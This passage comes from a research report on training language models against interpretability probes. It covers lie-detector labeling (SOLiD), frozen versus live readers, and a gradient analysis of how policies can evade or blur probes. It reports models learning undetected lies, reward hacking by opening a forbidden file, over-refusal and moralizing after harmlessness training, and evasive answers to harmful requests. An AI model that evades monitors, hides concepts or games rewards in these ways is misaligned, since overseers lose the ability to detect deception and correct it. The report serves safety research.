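On ten standard benchmarks, the trained policy scored about the same as the original model. The largest change was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of these tests are weak evidence, because Prasad and colleagues measured scores for the original model that were far below the published ones. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, for example, they measured 23.3%, while Google reports 83.8%. They suggest that differences in prompting and scoring may be responsible.

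Without inserted repairs, the policy made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become vague. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time.

The repairs look less impressive when read individually. Prasad and colleagues print 20 randomly chosen repairs, seven of which Gemini graded as complete fixes. All seven deny the claim and then add something fairly general. In one, the policy retracted its claim about a made-up 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and said that he had published his main ideas in research papers. This is true but omits the famous paper he published that year. Denying a claim and adding a safe generality may be an easy way to get a high readout, despite the check for specificity.

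Half of the eight retractions in the sample were flawed, mostly because the policy withdrew too much. In one case, it gave the wrong conference and authors for a paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known learning algorithm, then said it didn't recognize the algorithm at all. Such mistakes can disrupt the rest of an answer. In a discussion of a real US Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy wrongly said it had never heard of the case, then kept returning to it and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of behavior in about 3% of answers.

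### Testing the probes after training

Prasad and colleagues tested whether training had changed the policy's activations so much that the probes no longer worked on them. They had the policy write 32 repairs for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose among them, once with activations from the original Gemma and once with the policy's own. The chosen repairs succeeded 55.5% of the time with the original model's activations and 55.3% with the policy's. The paper's text mentions a single seed, but its results include three, all showing the same pattern.

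This lets users run only one model. The monitoring probes also kept working, detecting 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's. In a related experiment, *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe during reinforcement learning to reduce reasoning that a model writes for show. The probe's weights stayed fixed, and after training it still perfectly separated such reasoning from genuine reasoning.

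However, the transfer test is less demanding than it appears, because the success rate might have fallen by only a few points even if the probes had stopped working on the policy's activations. A single repair from the trained policy, with no selection, succeeds 52% of the time, and choosing among 32 repairs adds only about three points. Some of that gain may come from the majority vote on the action, which doesn't use the probes. The test also covers only 360 steps.

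Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their setup, "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't really compare the two, because the reward came from a frozen copy and changing the policy's own representations wouldn't have raised it. The transfer test shows that the representations didn't drift far as a side effect of training, but it doesn't show what would happen if drift raised the reward. The researchers call the result "only a first data point".

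The policy could still have learned to write text that fooled the frozen copy. The main evidence against this is that the share of repairs Gemini graded as successful rose from 17% to 52% during training. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire cofounder and chief scientist Tom McGrath argues that the policy could hardly have learned to fool both the probe and a smarter model with web search.

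His argument works against tricks that exploit quirks of the probe alone, like the orderly style that fooled the Countdown probe, but it is weaker against errors that the probe and Gemini share. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results. If it tends to call obscure but true claims false when it can't find a source, the probes will learn to do the same, training will reward the policy for withdrawing such claims, and the evaluation will count each withdrawal as a success. The team checked more than 500 of Gemini's labels and grades by hand with their own web searches, but they don't report how often Gemini was wrong. An evaluation by human experts, or by a model that had no part in the labeling, would be more convincing.

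### Training harder

McGrath also says that when the team pushed the training further, the model became incoherent, so they stopped. According to him, this happened before the policy had learned to subvert the probe, and they never saw it do so.

This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that developers would notice a problem and stop in time. But it also means nobody knows what the policy would have learned if it had stayed coherent for longer, as it might with a stronger model or a better training method. McGrath doesn't say whether the reward kept rising as the text got worse. If it did, the policy was already exploiting the reward in an obvious way.

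Nothing else in this training rewarded the policy for making things up. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, suggests in the interview that the outcome might be different with competing incentives, such as raters who also rewarded confident answers. McGrath agrees that this would be a good experiment. Wong, Engels and Nanda later tried something similar with a live reader in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). When the reward for writing biographies favored detail, a simple probe penalty did not reduce hallucination. Their setup also differed in other ways, including a smaller model, so the result doesn't show whether a frozen reader would have helped.

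The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises much the same objection to Goodfire's program as Yudkowsky. Goodfire founders McGrath and Balsam are also cautious. McGrath says developers should not yet train frontier models this way, because it could interfere with plans to use interpretability as an independent test of a model's safety. Balsam prefers to start with problems like hallucination, where the stakes are low and researchers can measure the results carefully. He would not currently recommend using these methods to make a model less deceptive.

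## Using a lie detector to label training data

A probe can influence training without supplying the reward. Developers can use it to choose which training examples to check carefully, then train the model in the ordinary way on the resulting labels. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on deception, the problem for which Balsam would not yet recommend Goodfire's methods. Depending on the settings, their trained models lied in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of answers.

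They call the scheme SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. It assumes that a developer has two kinds of labelers. Cheap labelers can't recognize a convincing lie and usually prefer it to the truth. Expensive labelers can tell the difference and prefer the truth. The scheme has four steps:

1. Expensive labelers mark a small sample of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer fits a probe to this sample.
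3. The probe reads all the other answers. Those it flags as lies go to the expensive labelers, and the rest go to the cheap ones.
4. The developer trains the policy on the labelers' preferences.

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that training still rewards lies the detector misses. They studied the scheme because they expect developers to adopt something like it to save money.

### The data and the detector

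The experiments use DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave generated with several commercial language models. Each example has a system prompt containing some facts, a user's question, one truthful answer and one deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app's log records that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that it happened and mentions that usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive if the earlier text directly contradicts it.

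Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples for the detector, 90% for training the policy and 5% for the final evaluation. The detector is a linear probe on the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, at the last token of the answer. Its AUC was 0.993.

The detector also needs a threshold for flagging answers. A lower threshold catches more lies but wrongly flags more truthful answers. At one setting, the detector caught about 68% of lies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers. At another, it caught about 91% and wrongly flagged 1%. Catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10%. Every false alarm leads to an expensive review, so developers have a reason to choose a threshold that misses some lies.

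### From flags to preferences

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labelers. They assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie, then used these values in the Bradley-Terry formula to decide which answer the labeler would choose.

For an undetected lie, the formula gives sigmoid(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73, so the labeler prefers the lie to the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, it gives sigmoid(−1 − 1) ≈ 0.12. Cundy and Gleave print 5% for a detected lie, but that figure matches a difference of 3, the gap between an undetected lie and a detected one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from the same organization, uses the same values and gives 12%.

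If the detector catches 70% of lies, the lie wins 0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 30%, of all comparisons. The average value of a lie is then 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, well below the 1 for telling the truth. A policy that lied without regard to the detector would do worse than an honest one. Lying does better than honesty only if the policy's lies escape detection much more often than the lies in the data do.

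Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on these preferences. The first fits a reward model to them and then uses GRPO, a policy gradient method, with eight answers to each question. This is on-policy training, meaning the model learns from its own answers. The second is direct preference optimization, an off-policy method that learns only from the answers already in the data. Both start from a model fine-tuned to imitate the preferred answers, which also serves as the reference for the KL penalty. The detector is not used after labeling. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

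### How often the trained models lied

The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches in the data | Policy's answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, lying fell abruptly as the detector improved. Policies lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and became mostly honest when it caught substantially more. With off-policy training, lying increased only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

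The original Llama model already lied 22% of the time, often because the system prompt said that outsiders were forcing it to lie, or because the lie was harmless. The off-policy rate of just under 25% therefore means the model was about as honest as before. The on-policy run that ended at 8% was an improvement over the original model.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. In on-policy training with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty (β below 0.05) produced policies that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. Lying fell toward zero as the penalty increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. In off-policy training with a similar detector, lying stayed below 10% even with a very weak penalty.

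### Why exploration matters

An on-policy method can try different answers and learn which ones the reward model scores highly. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, giving five truthful answers, two lies the detector would catch and one it would miss. If the reward model has learned the labelers' values exactly, the average reward is (5 × 1 − 2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/8 ≈ 0.63. Subtracting this average gives each truthful answer a score of about +0.38, each detectable lie −1.63 and the undetectable lie +1.38. The update favors the undetectable lie most strongly, so the policy will produce more lies like it and can refine them further.

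Off-policy training shows the policy only one pair of finished answers per question. The policy can learn roughly how often labelers prefer lies, but it gets little information about which lies the detector misses. This fits the gradual increase in lying that Cundy and Gleave observed.

Exploration helps the policy lie only if the reward model can distinguish detected lies from undetected ones. The training data contained 58,500 lies. A detector that catches 68% of them misses about 18,700, while one that catches 91% misses about 5,300. Cundy and Gleave suggest that, with the 91% detector, the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common.

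Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. An undetected lie is worth one point more than the truth, so with β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, its odds increase by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model told such a lie once in 1,000 answers, the best policy would tell it about 96% of the time. With β = 0.5, the factor is only about 7, and the lie would remain below 1%. So at the default penalty, the honest policies were probably honest because the reward model had failed to learn the labelers' preference for undetected lies.

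One of Cundy and Gleave's experiments supports this interpretation. They trained a stronger reward model directly on the values 2, 1 and −1 instead of on the noisy preferences. It generally led to more lying, and the detector had to catch a larger share of lies before the policy became honest. But the reward model's accuracy may not fully explain the lying. When the detector's catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognized rose from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's lying jumped from about 25% to 90%. The exponential in the formula could explain some of that jump, because it turns small differences in average reward into large differences in behavior.

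Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling. Some of this conflicts with current practice. On-policy methods usually produce better models, and developers of reasoning models increasingly use a weak KL penalty or none.

### When the scheme saves money

Half of the answers in the main experiment were lies, so the detector sent a large share of the answers to expensive labelers. Checking the same number of answers at random would also have made lying a losing strategy on average.

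The detector has an advantage over random checks when lies are rare. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies, and a cheaper detector that catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. Fitting the detector takes about 3,000 expensive labels, and reviewing the flagged answers takes another 15,000. With the detector, a lie is worth 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4 on average. If the developer spent the same 18,000 labels on random checks, they would cover 15% of the answers, and a lie would be worth 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average, more than a truthful answer. These calculations assume that the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector.

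A variant, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged answer without asking an expensive labeler, so truthful answers that the detector flags by mistake also get a value of −1. In 2025 this worked about as well as the full scheme with moderately sensitive detectors, but lying increased again when the detector caught 90–100% of lies and produced more false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw no such increase, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers. They suggest that clearly honest answers may still have received higher rewards than ambiguous ones, but they did not test this.

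### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size among models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model should make the detector more accurate, but it should also let the reward model learn the labelers' weaknesses from fewer examples. To test which effect is stronger, Hollinsworth and colleagues used five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used only on-policy training, where deception is most likely. Because the same β allows different amounts of drift in different models, they adjusted β continuously to keep the KL divergence near 0.15.

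The team's main measure is undetected deception, the share of all answers that are lies the detector misses. With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the largest Llama model. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. The team trained the largest Llama model only once per setting, but for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, the downward trend was statistically significant even without that model.

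The detector caught 99% of the lies among the prepared answers in DolusChat, but 14% of the answers the policy wrote after training were lies it missed. The two figures cover different answers, and the evaluation used a fixed, high threshold that flags fewer answers. Still, the detector missed most of the lies that remained in policies trained with sensitive detectors.

Better detectors account for only part of the improvement. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models tend to make things up. In most sets of runs, undetected deception depended about equally on how often the reference model already told undetected lies and on how strongly the reward model favored them. With less sensitive detectors, larger reward models favored undetected lies more, but the greater honesty of large reference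 models outweighed this effect. Training reduced undetected deception below the reference model's level when the models were larger and the detectors caught at least 90% of lies.

Another test suggests that the detectors are best at recognizing lies told on instruction. The team had Llama models write truthful and deceptive answers, usually prompting the deceptive ones with an instruction to deceive. The detector scored the lie above the truthful answer to the same question in 90–100% of pairs when the model was instructed to lie, but in only 53–72% when it lied without being asked. It flagged 9% of the unprompted lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the missed lies were subtle, and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so a few may not count as lies. But cheap labelers are also most likely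 to miss subtle, unprompted lies.

### Detectors trained on different data

A developer may not have labeled lies from the task the model is learning, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on two other datasets and used them to label DolusChat. MASK puts models under pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains simple true and false statements. The trained policies were about as honest as before, especially with sensitive detectors, but the detectors wrongly flagged many more truthful answers. The table gives the reported share of truthful answers wrongly flagged when the detector caught 90% of lies.

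| Detector's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

If the detector wrongly flags 0.3% of the 58,500 truthful answers, it causes about 180 unnecessary reviews. At 67%, it causes about 39,000, and the scheme no longer saves much review work.

A detector's reliability depends on which model wrote the answers as well as on their topic. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a detector to other models' answers and then used it on answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the most sensitive settings flagged more than half of the truthful answers as lies. They advise developers to match the detector's data to the policy's training data before investing in larger models.

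A detector can also learn the wrong concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector to DolusChat using Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on other data. It did well on falsehoods told by characters such as a flat-earther, with an AUC of about 0.90. In another test, the model had to answer a simple question in a given format, such as square brackets, and only the false answer followed the format. The AUC was 0.03, so the detector nearly always rated the false answer as more honest. It had apparently learned to treat following instructions as a sign of honesty. In SOLiD, a false answer that follows instructions could therefore go straight to the cheap labelers.

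More training data may help detectors work in new settings. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained detectors on about 163,000 conversations from 28 groups, then used them to spot AI agents working on a hidden side task. The detectors kept improving at this as the team trained them on more of the conversations.

### Assumptions built into the experiments

The simulated labelers are designed to prefer undetected lies, all at the same rate. This makes the experiments a demanding test of whether a policy will exploit its detector, but they can't measure how often real labelers would reward lying, which studies with human raters address. Every comparison also pairs a lie with a truthful answer, whereas real preference data includes many pairs of honest answers that differ in quality. DolusChat has no measure of quality, so the experiments don't show whether the scheme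 makes a model less helpful.

The lies are also unusually easy to check, because the facts that contradict them are in the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues concede that a monitor that reads the text would do better than a probe on this task. Probes would be more useful for lies about something only the model knows, but neither study included such lies in its training.

The detector is also fixed and uses the original model's activations, so the experiments don't show whether a policy would learn to represent lies differently if that helped it escape detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues did fit new probes to the trained policies' own activations. These gave the same rates of undetected deception, within the variation between runs, so using the original model's activations had not made the policies look more honest than they were.

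## How training can separate a readout from its concept

The lie detector in those experiments read the original model, so a policy could gain nothing by changing its own activations. Yudkowsky's 2022 objection applies most directly when a policy can benefit from such changes. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favors better thoughts and partly favors bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The outcome of training depends on how large each effect is, which he doesn't estimate.

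### Two terms in the gradient

A short derivation separates the two parts. Suppose the policy π gives answer y with probability π(y), and the reader gives that answer the readout r(y). The average reward is

E[r] = Σ π(y) · r(y)

With a live reader, both factors depend on the weights that training adjusts. Write ∇ for the list of numbers that describes how a small change in each weight affects a quantity. The product rule gives

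∇E[r] = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇r(y)

and because ∇π = π · ∇log π, this equals

∇E[r] = E[r · ∇log π] + E[∇r]

The first part, E[r · ∇log π], is the ordinary policy gradient. It makes high-scoring answers more likely without changing any answer's score, so we can call it the behavior term. The second part, E[∇r], keeps the answers fixed and changes the activations they produce to raise their scores. We can call it the representation term. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives the same split for any calculation that mixes random choices with smooth functions. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply it to training on internal concepts in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They work at Goodfire, which has a stake in the method.

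Both terms can help or harm, so they don't correspond exactly to Yudkowsky's good and bad parts. The behavior term can raise the readout by making answers honest or by favoring dishonest answers that wrongly score as honest. The representation term can improve behavior, because later layers use the activations it changes, but it can also raise the score of a false statement without changing the statement's wording.

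The representation term also gives training a much more detailed signal. For a linear probe with readout w · h + b, the quickest way to raise the readout is to move the activations h along w, and the representation term pushes every token's activations in that direction. The behavior term is based on only one number per answer, or a few.

### Four ways to connect the reader

The table compares four arrangements.

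| Arrangement | Representation term | How the readout can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Live reader, with gradients through it | Present | Activations move to raise the score, or the policy finds answers the reader misjudges |
| Live reader, used only as a reward number | Dropped | Activations drift as a side effect, or the policy finds misjudged answers |
| Frozen reader | Zero | The policy finds misjudged answers |
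| Reader refitted during training | Present if gradients pass through the reader | The concept takes a form that refitting can't recover, or the policy finds misjudged answers |

Fel and colleagues compared three of these on Countdown puzzles with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. The prompt told the model not to open a file containing the target number. The target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so a model that learned this pattern could earn the full reward without opening the file. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The team then subtracted a score for forbidden file access from the reward. In the three versions, they read this score from the live network with gradients, from the live network as a plain number, and from a frozen reference model.

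All three versions nearly eliminated the cheating, but they reduced the original probe's accuracy by different amounts. On held-out text processed by the trained policies, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through the probe's score, but only to 0.87–0.90 when they did not. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case, so the models still represented the forbidden action clearly.

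A second experiment isolates the representation term more directly. The team trained two chat models to be less harmful, using a loss computed on a frozen copy, then added a penalty whose gradient passed through a fixed probe on the network being trained. Adding the penalty lowered the original probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 on Mistral-7B and from 0.84 to 0.74 on a Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Each setting had only one run, but the direction of the change matches the Countdown result, which averaged three runs.

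*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* similarly found that its linear probes stayed usable when the model learned from preferred and rejected answers. But when supervised fine-tuning included the probe's score in the loss, the probes had to be retrained to stay useful.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse than differentiating through a probe, because the model might learn to avoid triggering many probes and not just one. The results so far count against this guess, since not differentiating through the probe has protected it.

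A live network's activations can still drift when the gradient is dropped. If the drift happens to raise the scores of some false answers, the behavior term will make those answers more common. How much drift to expect is unclear. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured three concept directions before and after reinforcement learning that didn't use them as a reward. The cosine between the old and new directions was at least 0.99, even when the model had learned to cheat. But in the Countdown runs without gradients through the probe, Fel and colleagues found cosines of only 0.65 to 0.75 between the original probe's direction and a refitted one.

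A probe can still work after a concept's direction changes, because many directions can separate the same two groups of activations. In the harmlessness experiment, Mistral's harmfulness direction rotated by about 50° during training with a reward from a frozen copy, yet the original probe's AUC was still 0.84.

Freezing the probe keeps the reward from drifting, but the model can still learn to exploit the reward through the text it writes. Fel and colleagues continued training against a frozen probe for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The original probe still worked on the policies' activations, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.86, and the harmfulness score was close to zero. But neither measure showed that the answers to harmful requests had become long moralizing speeches or chains of refusals, or that the models answered only 40% and 58% of a set of harmless requests.

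### A race between honesty and drift

A small calculation shows when the behavior term wins. A model gives a true answer with probability p and a false one otherwise. The reader scores a true answer 1. It initially scores a false answer −1, but drift in the representation adds d to that. False answers also earn a bonus of 1 from the rest of the reward, perhaps because raters like confident details. A false answer is therefore worth −1 + d + 1 = d, and the average reward is

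J = p + (1 − p)d

Raising p slightly increases J at a rate of 1 − d, which is the behavior term. Raising d slightly increases J at a rate of 1 − p, which is the representation term. Let k measure how easily training moves d compared with p. If training follows both terms, then

p grows at rate 1 − d

d grows at rate k(1 − p)

Drift and the model's increasing honesty slow each other. A more honest model gives fewer false answers whose scores could rise, and as drift raises those scores, becoming more honest adds less reward.

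The quantity (1 − d)² − k(1 − p)² determines whether p or d reaches 1. Its rate of change is −2k(1 − d)(1 − p) + 2k(1 − p)(1 − d), which is zero, so it stays constant throughout training. Starting from p = 0.5 and d = 0, it equals 1 − k/4. If k is below 4, this is positive, so d can never reach 1, and p rises until every answer is true. If k is above 4, it is negative, so p can never reach 1, and d does. If k is exactly 4, both approach 1 but never reach it.

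| k | What happens first | The other value at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p reaches 1 | d = 0 |
| 3 | p reaches 1 | d = 0.5 |
| 6 | d reaches 1 | p = 0.71 |
| 16 | d reaches 1 | p = 0.57 |

Once d passes 1, false answers earn more reward than true ones, and p starts to fall. With k = 6, the model's share of true answers rises from 50% to 71% and then falls back to 50%. By then, d has reached 2, and the reader gives true and false answers the same score.

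A readout can fail as a reward before it stops ranking answers correctly. At d = 1, the reader still gives every true answer 1 and every false answer 0, so its AUC is perfect, but the gap between them has become too small to outweigh the bonus.

With a frozen reader, k = 0 and no drift enters the reward. If the reader scores every false answer −1, true answers always earn 1 more than false ones, and training favors honesty. But if the policy produces a false answer that scores 0.5, the bonus raises its reward to 1.5, which is more than a true answer earns. A policy gradient will then make that false answer more common, even without drift.

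A larger bonus makes honesty harder to learn and leaves less room for drift. For a bonus B below 2, training from the same starting point still leads to honesty if k is below 4(2 − B)². Raising B from 1 to 1.5 lowers this limit from 4 to 1. At B = 2, a false answer earns as much as a true one from the start, and above that, even a frozen reader with no blind spots can't make true answers earn more than false ones.

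The outcome also depends on how truthful the model is at the start. With the original bonus of 1, training leads to honesty if k is below 1/(1 − p)², where p is the initial share of true answers. This limit is 100 for a model that starts out 90% truthful and about 1.2 for one that starts out 10% truthful.

The numbers are invented, and the equations simplify real training. They assume that gradients flow through a live reader. If the readout is used only as a reward number, training doesn't directly push d upward, though d may drift. Real policy gradients also slow down when one kind of answer becomes rare, so p tends to approach 1 without reaching it. The few remaining false answers then keep pushing d upward. A readout that still tracks its concept after a short run might not after a long one, even if k is small.

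### The easiest-path reply

Nanda replies to Yudkowsky that training generally takes the path of least resistance. The reader has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task. But if the wanted behavior also does well, the reader only has to be harder to break than the behavior is to learn, which he thinks is much easier to achieve. As partial support, he cites his work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training.

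Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls the same idea "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients. The company accepts that simply differentiating through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. It also describes another failure, in which a model trains on arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. Engineers who want only the arithmetic might remove the "pirate" direction from each update, but the training text still rewards talking like a pirate, so the model learns to represent the pirate voice in another way. Goodfire favors methods that change what the training signal rewards, and reports that these have kept working through substantial training so far.

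The race supports the logic of this reply. The reader doesn't have to be perfect, because any k below the limit leads to honesty. But the limit depends on more than the reader. The same reader could succeed with a bonus of 1 and fail with a bonus of 1.5, or succeed on a mostly honest model and fail on a mostly dishonest one. Success in one training run is therefore weak evidence that a reader will be hard enough to break in a run with different incentives.

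The easiest path can also change during training. Honesty may be easier to learn than evasion at first, but the model can run out of honest improvements to make. Suppose it doesn't know the answer to three questions in ten and has no way to decline them. Then p can't rise above 0.7, and d grows at a rate of at least 0.3k for as long as training continues. Even with k = 1, well below the limit of 4, d eventually passes 1 and lying starts to increase the model's reward.

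This helps explain why some experiments have gone better than others. Fel and colleagues' puzzles had an easy, honest way to earn the full reward. Gemma could stay honest by withdrawing a claim it didn't know how to correct. But for the small model that Yeung and Ramaswamy rewarded with a correctness probe, an orderly writing style may have been much easier to learn than harder arithmetic. The reply is most convincing when developers provide an easy honest option, and least convincing when the reward is for an ability the model lacks.

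Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimization could plausibly make evasion the easier path. The successful runs so far have used modest-sized models and fairly short training, so their results aren't evidence of how k changes with scale. A more capable model might learn honest behavior faster, which would help, but it might also have more ways to represent the same concept.

### Arguments for and against refitting

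If the activations move away from the probe, one obvious remedy is to refit the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) tested this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. Gradients passed through the probe to the network being trained, and a KL penalty kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. The paper calls a probe "frozen" if its weights stay fixed, but the network it reads still changes, so it isn't a frozen reader in this report's sense.

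Training against a fixed harmfulness probe reduced the probe's loss to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together to the probe's "harmless" side, but the two groups remained separate. Refitting the probe after every update reduced harmfulness substantially. Training against refitted dishonesty probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of them.

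Refitting the reader can help honesty win the race. With k = 6, drift wins if nobody intervenes. Suppose developers refit the reader just as d reaches 1. This resets d to zero, but the model keeps the honesty it has gained, so it starts the new race giving true answers 71% of the time. From there, honesty wins as long as k is below about 12.

Nanda expects refitting to make the technique more effective, but he also fears it could produce a model that no simple probe can read. After training against a fixed probe, developers can probably recover the concept by fitting a new one, but repeated refitting also penalizes whatever each new probe finds. In the race, part of d would stay behind after each refit.

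One commenter on Nanda's post disagreed, arguing that if a representation has moved once in a way that a new linear probe could follow, it will probably move the same way again. For Nanda's argument to hold, there must be a reason why the next move would be more complicated.

Fel and colleagues offer a possible reason, based on a small artificial network. They repeatedly removed the direction that encoded an unwanted feature, while the task still rewarded the network for using that feature. With at least 20 training steps between removals, the network rebuilt the feature along a new direction, and a linear probe explained 90–93% of its variation. With 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%. But the network was still using the feature in a form that linear probes couldn't read, since its accuracy stayed at about 0.80 (the best possible was 0.806) and a small nonlinear probe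 explained 99% of the feature's variation.

This probably happens because the network rebuilds a linear code quickly but loses it at each removal, while a nonlinear code grows slowly but survives. Frequent removal therefore gives the nonlinear code time to take over. This is only one run of a toy network, and removing a direction outright is harsher than penalizing a score. In Libon and colleagues' much larger models, which trained for at most 50 steps, a new linear probe still detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85–0.90 and dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98–0.99. Refitting has therefore worked in short runs, but Nanda's concern is about longer training pressure.

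A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggested including the probe's fitting in the differentiable calculation. Rotating the representation would then gain nothing, because the probe would rotate with it. The commenter accepted that a nonlinear code could still defeat this method, but doubted that training would usually find one.

Refitting the probe doesn't necessarily stop the policy from exploiting it through the text it writes. Libon and colleagues always refitted on the same labeled examples, processed by the latest version of the network. This corrects for changes in the activations but gives the probe no examples of the new kinds of answers the policy has started to write. After training, the models rarely refused harmful requests outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken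 fajitas, and many answers to other harmful requests were disrupted text. To correct these errors, developers would have to label the policy's new answers, as they do when they retrain a reward model.

### Whether the concept is lost, moved or hidden

When a probe fails, the network may have lost the concept, moved it, or kept it in a form the probe can't use. Fel and colleagues produced examples of all three with an image model that had to tell land birds from water birds. The background always matched the bird in the training pictures, and they penalized the model for relying on the background.

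Some penalties made the model stop representing the background in its final layer. Pictures of the same kind of bird on land and on water produced nearly the same activations, and even a newly fitted nonlinear probe couldn't recover the difference. This could be a good result for a background, but it could be a serious loss when the goal is honesty, because a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones can't select the true ones.

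When the team penalized a fixed direction, the model moved the background to a different direction. The old probe failed, but a new linear probe could find the concept again. In the harmlessness experiment, a longer run with gradients through the probe lowered the original probe's AUC to 0.30 on Mistral, meaning that the probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. New linear probes had AUCs of 0.83–0.87.

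The concept can also stay in place while the readout stops detecting it. In the simplest case, the activations shift, as Libon and colleagues observed with their fixed probe. Harmful text stayed distinct from harmless text but no longer crossed the probe's threshold. A nonlinear code is harder to detect. Suppose x is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is an unrelated feature that is equally often +1 and −1. If the network stores c and the product x · c, but not x itself, the average activations for true and false statements are identical, and no linear probe can separate the two groups. A later layer can still recover x exactly by multiplying the two stored numbers, because x · c · c = x.

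Something like this happened in the bird model. The team equalized the average activations for the two backgrounds at a middle layer. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe's AUC was above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again because the network had converted the background information back into a linear form.

In Yudkowsky's argument, a concept that has moved or become hidden is worse than one that is lost, because the model can still use it after the people monitoring the model have lost access to it.

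### How the earlier cases fit

Most of the earlier cases had no representation term, and most of their failures came through behavior. Byrnes's plan for human flourishing keeps the reward from directly changing the beliefs the reader depends on, but the AI could still favor plans that the reader scores wrongly. Curiosity agents received their readout as a plain number and exploited it by seeking out random events. Policies trained against reward models, which are normally frozen, overoptimized them by changing only the text they produced. An assistant trained with Internal Coherence Maximization can likewise exploit only the reward model fitted to the method's labels.

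Confidence rewards are unusual because they are computed from the policy's own output probabilities, so the behavior term alone can change the reading. As the derivation would suggest, Zhao and colleagues' training was more reliable with a policy gradient than when they differentiated through the measure.

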